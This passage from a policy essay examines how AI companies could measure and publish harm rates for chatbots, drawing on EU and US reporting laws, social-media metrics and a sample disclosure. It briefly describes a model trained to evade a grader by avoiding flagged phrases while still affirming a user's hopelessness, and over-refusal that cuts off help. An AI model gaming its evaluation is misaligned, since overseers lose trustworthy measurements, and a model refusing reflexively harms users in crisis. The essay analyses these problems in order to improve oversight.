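Many regulators set stricter limits for vulnerable people. US oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet lower limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Britain went further after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, and began to license companies that sell certain adventure activities to young people. It normally reserves licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. HSE explains that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that offer such activities to the young. An analyst who looked only at the historic death rate, which was low, might have called the licensing an overreaction.

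The same reasoning would justify stricter limits for teenagers who use chatbots, but a company can apply such limits only if it knows which users are teenagers. If the company responds by refusing to discuss suicide with them, some will lose a source of help. A limit on bad replies to teenagers seems better than a limit on the number of conversations they have about suicide.

Stricter limits for children are a form of severity weighting, in which some harms count for more than others. Any single rate that covers several kinds of harm needs weights, and a company that just adds up the events is giving each the same weight. The harms in this invented example are per billion conversations.

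| | Deaths | Hospital admissions | Total if a death counts as 1 admission | As 10 | As 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 100 | 104 | 140 | 500 |
| Model B | 1 | 200 | 201 | 210 | 300 |

Model A looks safer than model B if a death counts as 10 hospital admissions but less safe if it counts as 100, and the order changes at about 33. Statistics can't determine which weight is right. HSE says there are no generally agreed values even for comparing a child's death with an elderly person's, or a death from a dreaded disease such as cancer with other deaths. When the ranking of two models depends on the weights, the company should report that instead of choosing one set of weights.

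Waymo avoids the problem by giving a separate rate for each level of severity. It includes deaths in the rate for serious injuries, because a car that killed people but rarely injured them would otherwise look safe.

### Rare catastrophes

Weights help little with a disaster that has never happened. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That averages 100 deaths a year, or an annual risk of 1 in 80 million for each of the world's 8 billion people, which is far inside HSE's broadly acceptable band.

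HSE's limit for large accidents leads to a very different conclusion. The limit is set for accidents that kill 50 people, and one common way to extend it to larger ones is to reduce the tolerable likelihood in proportion to the number of deaths. An event that kills a million people should then happen no more than once in 100 million years, so the model's risk would be 10,000 times too high. HSE designed the limit for industrial sites, so the exact figure means little for AI, but the individual risk clearly leaves out most of what makes such an attack unacceptable.

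Suppose the same model also handles suicidal users better than its predecessor, preventing 200 deaths a year. Since 200 is more than 100, someone who cares only about the average number of deaths should release it. One reply is that losing a million people at once is worse than losing them one at a time, because a society may never recover. HSE similarly notes that some consequences are too extreme to accept, however unlikely.

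Even someone who rejects that argument has reason to hesitate, because the 1 in 10,000 is mostly expert judgement, while a company might be able to measure the 200 with a good experiment. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the average is 1,000 deaths a year, which is far too many to justify the release.

The company could not detect the mistake from its incident data. Even if the risk of an attack were 1 in 1,000 a year, there would be a 99% chance of a decade without one, during which the measured death rate from attacks would be zero. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. Testers can check before release whether a model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. If it does, the company can withhold the model or add safeguards, even if its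 rate of everyday harm is low.

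## What companies must report and what a usable published rate needs

A regulator can hold a company to a limit on harm only if it knows the company's harm rate. The main AI reporting laws in the European Union, California and New York don't require companies to calculate one. Most require reports of individual incidents, and one requires a yearly count, but none requires a company to state how many conversations or users the incidents came from.

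### What European law collects

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for models and for the systems built on them. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), shows that these rules have applied since August 2025, but developers could not at first be fined for breaking them.

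The Code of Practice sets more precise deadlines for a first report from companies that sign it: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm act legal, notes the Commission's assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

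*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. As soon as the provider finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, it must notify the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

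This duty formally began on 2 August 2026, but it probably applies to almost nothing yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the amendments did not move the dates of duties they don't mention, which include Article 73.

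Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Mengesha and colleagues observe that neither this article nor the Code of Practice specifies how to analyse the data. The Commission was going to impose a standard monitoring plan, but the amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The template would be a sensible place to ask for usage figures, since a company that already monitors its system could add the number of users or decisions with little extra work.

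Once the high-risk rules apply, the number of reports will probably rise even if the systems are no more dangerous. The rules don't cover a system already on the market unless its provider significantly changes the design, with an exception for systems that public authorities use. Suppose 1,000 systems each cause one reportable incident a year. If the rules cover 100 of them in 2028 and 300 in 2029, reports will triple while harm stays the same.

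The reports will also go to different places. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems in these groups therefore go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights, and providers report injuries under other laws. National authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident reported to them, so the Commission could count those. But Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to combine the reports or publish them.

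Article 73 helps with models that change suddenly, because it bars providers from altering a system in a way that could affect the investigation until they have informed the authorities.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest models. The state's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and takes effect in 2027.

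| Law | What the company reports | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Nothing required |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National authority or AI Office | Nothing required |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | California's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
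| SB 243 | The number of times the chatbot referred users to crisis services | Yearly, from July 2027 | California's Office of Suicide Prevention | The data, on the office's website |
| RAISE Act | Incidents like those under SB 53 | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | No individual reports |

Mengesha and colleagues describe SB 53 and the RAISE Act as covering only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither law would normally require a company to report the suicide of a 16-year-old after months of conversations with its chatbot. In Europe, a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so Article 73 wouldn't apply either. Article 55 might apply if the chatbot ran on a systemic-risk model and the company thought the model had contributed to the death.

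SB 243 is the only one of these laws aimed at this kind of harm, but the number it requires companies to report is hard to interpret. Suppose one chatbot has a million users, 1,000 of whom go through a suicidal crisis, and it refers 900 of them to a crisis line. Another has 10 million users, 10,000 of whom go through a crisis, and it also refers 900. Both companies report 900 referrals, although the first chatbot missed 10% of the crises and the second missed 91%. A company that improved its detection would report more referrals and might look more dangerous. As enacted in 2025, SB 243 limits the report to the referral count and a description of the company's procedures, so a company that wanted to add its number of users would have to publish it elsewhere.

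Some other countries also require reports, though sources disagree about which rules count. Mengesha and colleagues knew of no AI-specific reporting rules outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also lists South Korea and China, where AI companies must give users a way to report problems and must tell the government about illegal content. The sources may disagree because a duty to report illegal content is quite different from a duty to report injuries.

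A European ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 may create more demand for rates. It covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system isn't meant to produce such images can still break the law if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its safeguards are inadequate. The European Union counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A provider could hardly demonstrate a reduction without measuring how often its system produces them, but the law doesn't set a rate or say how to measure one.

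### Lessons from other industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, compares reporting in nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, drugs, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare). It describes each system by its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens to a report afterwards. The descriptions don't include exposure, which is reasonable for systems meant to learn from individual accidents, but AI regulators who copied the best of these systems would still not have a rate.

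The number of reports depends partly on who receives them. Regulators usually run compulsory systems because they can punish companies that stay silent. But a regulator may be reluctant to ask for reports that make its own supervision look bad, and companies may fear that it will use their reports against them. Aviation has both compulsory and voluntary systems, and NASA runs the best-known voluntary one because it does not regulate airlines. Similarly, AI companies might report severe incidents to the AI Office or a state agency, and near misses to a body that cannot issue fines.

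Wei and Heim also recommend separate reporting channels for different groups, because no single group sees everything. The longer version of the paper cites collisions between aircraft and wildlife as an example. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% filed by others. For chatbots, the equivalent groups might be users, relatives, psychiatrists and the company's own staff.

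Such overlap means somebody has to remove duplicates, but it also makes a capture–recapture estimate possible if each report has enough detail, such as the date and the model version, to match it with others. Wei and Heim found that some AI developers had no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms did not always record what harm had occurred.

### The social-media precedent

Social-media companies have published something closer to a harm rate for years. YouTube's "violative view rate" is the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, as judged by human reviewers who check a sample of what people watch. YouTube estimated the rate at 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. Meta also reports a share of views, which it calls "prevalence", but calculates it separately for each kind of content. It estimated that hate speech made up 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook in the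 third quarter of 2020.

Both companies divide by views because a rule-breaking video that a million people watch does more damage than one that nobody watches. The two would count equally in a tally of deleted videos, which would also rise whenever a company got better at deleting. The view rate also includes videos that automated systems missed, since reviewers look at a sample of everything.

A range as narrow as YouTube's 0.16–0.18% would require reviewers to judge about 650,000 views if it is a 95% interval from a purely random sample. A company can reduce that number by sampling more heavily from content that looks risky, as Pinterest does.

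The two figures can't show whether YouTube or Facebook was safer, because YouTube's covers nearly all of its rules and Facebook's covers only hate speech. Both also measure exposure to forbidden content rather than injury, much as AI companies' figures measure bad replies. The rate also depends on the rules. YouTube warned that its rate might rise for a while after it tightened a policy, because its systems would need time to find videos that the old policy had allowed.

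Meta later hired the accounting firm EY to audit its figures for the last quarter of 2021, and EY concluded that they were fairly stated according to Meta's criteria. Such an audit can catch missing data and arithmetic errors. But a company whose definition of hate speech is too narrow can still pass if it applies that definition correctly.

Outsiders can also roughly check the figures YouTube and Facebook publish by watching videos and reading public posts. They can't read private conversations between users and a chatbot, so the published method matters more for chatbots.

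### Lowering a rate without reducing harm

Suppose a company finds 1,000 harmful replies among 100 million conversations, a rate of 10 per million. It could lower that rate in several ways without changing any of the replies.

| Change | Flagged | Conversations | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 million | 10 |
| Count 100 million requests from a new spreadsheet tool | 1,000 | 200 million | 5 |
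| Flag only replies the classifier is very sure about | 600 | 100 million | 6 |
| Count only explicit encouragement of self-harm | 300 | 100 million | 3 |
| Leave out a companion app with 10 million conversations | 600 | 90 million | 6.7 |

If the company made all four changes, and each change to the numerator removed the same share of flags as it does alone, it would report 108 harmful replies in 190 million conversations. The rate would fall by 94%, to about 0.6 per million.

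Each change could have an honest reason. A stricter classifier threshold removes false alarms, a narrower category may be easier for reviewers to apply consistently, and the spreadsheet requests are real uses of the model. Whether or not the company acted in good faith, readers need to know what changed and what the rate would have been under the old method.

Williams and colleagues disclosed that their forecasts for OpenAI excluded file attachments, temporary chats and business customers. They left out attachments because of technical limits in their software, and privacy and contracts probably explain the other two exclusions. They state that their results best represent the remaining traffic, so it would be misleading to quote the resulting rate as the rate for all of OpenAI's products.

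A company can also lower its rate by training a model to satisfy the grader. If the grader flags phrases that encourage self-harm, the model may learn to avoid those phrases while still agreeing that a user's life is hopeless. Flags would then fall because the grader misses more bad replies. It would help to use different graders for training and measurement, and to have people read a fresh sample of replies after every release.

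Refusals can also distort a rate. A model that ended every conversation at the first mention of suicide would never encourage anyone to hurt themselves, but it would leave people without help they might have accepted. The definition of a bad reply therefore has to include unhelpful refusals.

### A minimum disclosure

The following invented disclosure contains what an outsider would need to interpret a rate and compare it with the next one.

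| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | A reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, under version 3 of the company's published rules |
| Period | July to September, all model versions, with their release dates |
| Sample | 10 million conversations, drawn at random from 4 billion |
| Exclusions | Business customers and temporary chats, about 1 billion conversations |
| Flagged by the grader | 1,000 |
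| Precision | 60%, from 400 flagged conversations that people read |
| Recall | 75%, from 200 known bad replies |
| Rate for all conversations | 80 per million (95% interval 70 to 91) |
| Rate for conversations about suicide | 4% of 20,000 |
| By age | 160 per million for under-18s, 71 for adults |
| By product | 260 per million for the companion app, 60 for the main chatbot |
| Changes in method | Version 3 of the rules is broader; version 2 would have given 65 per million |

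The estimated number of bad replies in the sample is

1,000 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 800

or 80 per million. If the company considered only the randomness of the 1,000 flags, its interval would run from 75 to 85. It is about twice as wide because people checked only 400 flagged conversations and 200 known bad replies. The relative standard errors are about 3% for the flags and 4% each for precision and recall, and together they come to

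√(0.032² + 0.041² + 0.041²) ≈ 0.066

or 6.6%. Reading more conversations would narrow the interval much more cheaply than enlarging the sample to 20 million. Even so, the interval is valid only if the 200 known bad replies resemble the ones the grader has to find in real traffic.

Readers need to know the size of the excluded traffic to calculate how much it could change the rate. If the 1 billion excluded conversations contained no bad replies, the rate across all 5 billion would be 64 per million. If they went wrong five times as often as the other 4 billion, it would be 144 per million.

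Publishing both rates helps because a company could lower either one without changing the other. Adding spreadsheet requests would lower only the 80 per million, and widening the definition of a conversation about suicide could lower only the 4%. Estimating the risk to a person would still require a rate per user, which the company could add by grouping the sampled conversations by account over the whole quarter.

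In the breakdown, the companion app's rate is more than four times the main chatbot's. If the app's share of conversations grew from 10% to 20%, the overall rate would rise from 80 to 100 per million even if neither product's rate changed. The age figures are less certain, because some teenagers claim to be adults and the company may have to guess users' ages.

The last row matters most for trends. The rate rose from 70 per million in one quarter to 80 in the next because the definition became broader. Under the old rules, it would have fallen to 65. A reader who saw only the 70 and the 80 might think the model had become worse.

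This disclosure would still not show how many people were hurt, but it would be enough to tell whether a model's bad replies had become more common, which no current law makes possible.

### Privacy and commercial objections

The published figures reveal little about any one user because they cover millions of conversations. But if only three teenagers in a small country were flagged, a breakdown by age and country could help someone identify them. A company could reduce this risk by combining small groups or several quarters of data.

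Checking the grader is the more serious privacy problem, because people have to read private conversations about suicide or delusions. Anthropic's researchers avoided this in their study of disempowerment, which is one reason their error rates are so uncertain. A company could ask users for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. It could also remove names and let a small, trained team read a few hundred conversations in a secure room. That intrusion seems justified to find out whether a rate is real, provided that users know their conversations may be read.

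European law makes some breakdowns difficult. A company might want to know whether its classifier misses more crises among one ethnic group or among people with a particular illness. The amended AI Act allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. They must delete the data after correcting the bias, and nobody outside the company may have access to it. An outside assessor could therefore review the method but not see the data collected under that provision.

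Companies may want to keep their traffic secret for commercial reasons. They could publish the sample size and the excluded share instead of the total number of conversations, and that would be enough to calculate nearly everything in the example. They might also worry that details of the classifier would help people evade it, but they can publish its error rates without publishing its threshold or instructions.

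A stronger objection is that honest companies would look worse. Suppose two companies each produce 1,000 bad replies in the same number of conversations. One company's grader catches 80% of them and the other's catches 20%. If neither grader raises false alarms, the first company reports 800 and the second reports 200. Customers, journalists and lawyers might conclude that the second is four times as safe. Publishing each grader's recall, the share of bad replies it catches, would correct the comparison, because dividing each company's count by its recall gives 1,000. But the second company has no reason to volunteer its recall, so a common standard would probably have to be compulsory.

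Companies could also fear that a published rate would become evidence in a lawsuit. That risk is real and is one reason to send detailed data to a body like NASA that cannot punish anyone. It is a weaker reason to withhold the rate altogether, because a company that knows its companion app has four times the usual rate of harm should expect people to ask what it did in response.

### Who could check the figures

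Anthropic and OpenAI both let in outside assessors in late 2026. Assessors with access to the sampling code and the totals from the server logs could check the company's arithmetic and whether it had left out a product. If they also read 400 flagged conversations, they could estimate the grader's precision to within about 5 percentage points.

Recall would be harder to check. The assessors could write 200 bad conversations, mix them into the stream that the grader reads, and count how many it catches. If it caught 150, they could estimate recall at 75%, give or take 6 points. But invented conversations may be more obvious than real ones, so the estimate would probably be too high. The assessors would also have to keep these conversations secret from whoever trains the grader.

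Assessors can do any of this only if their agreement with the company allows it. Someone who tests whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't need to see users' conversations, and the company has good reasons not to share them unnecessarily. Assessors who depend on the company's invitation may also hesitate to publish an embarrassing figure. At a minimum, a company that cites assessors to support its rate should state which data they saw and whether they chose the sample themselves.

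The AI Office can investigate the systems it supervises without a company's permission. It can demand information, inspect offices, order a company to keep data, appoint independent experts and auditors, and fine a company for misleading answers. But these powers are for enforcing the AI Act, which doesn't require companies to calculate a harm rate. Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, a company will have to follow a written monitoring plan for those systems. If the plan included a harm rate and a method for measuring it, the AI Office could probably check whether the company had followed that method.
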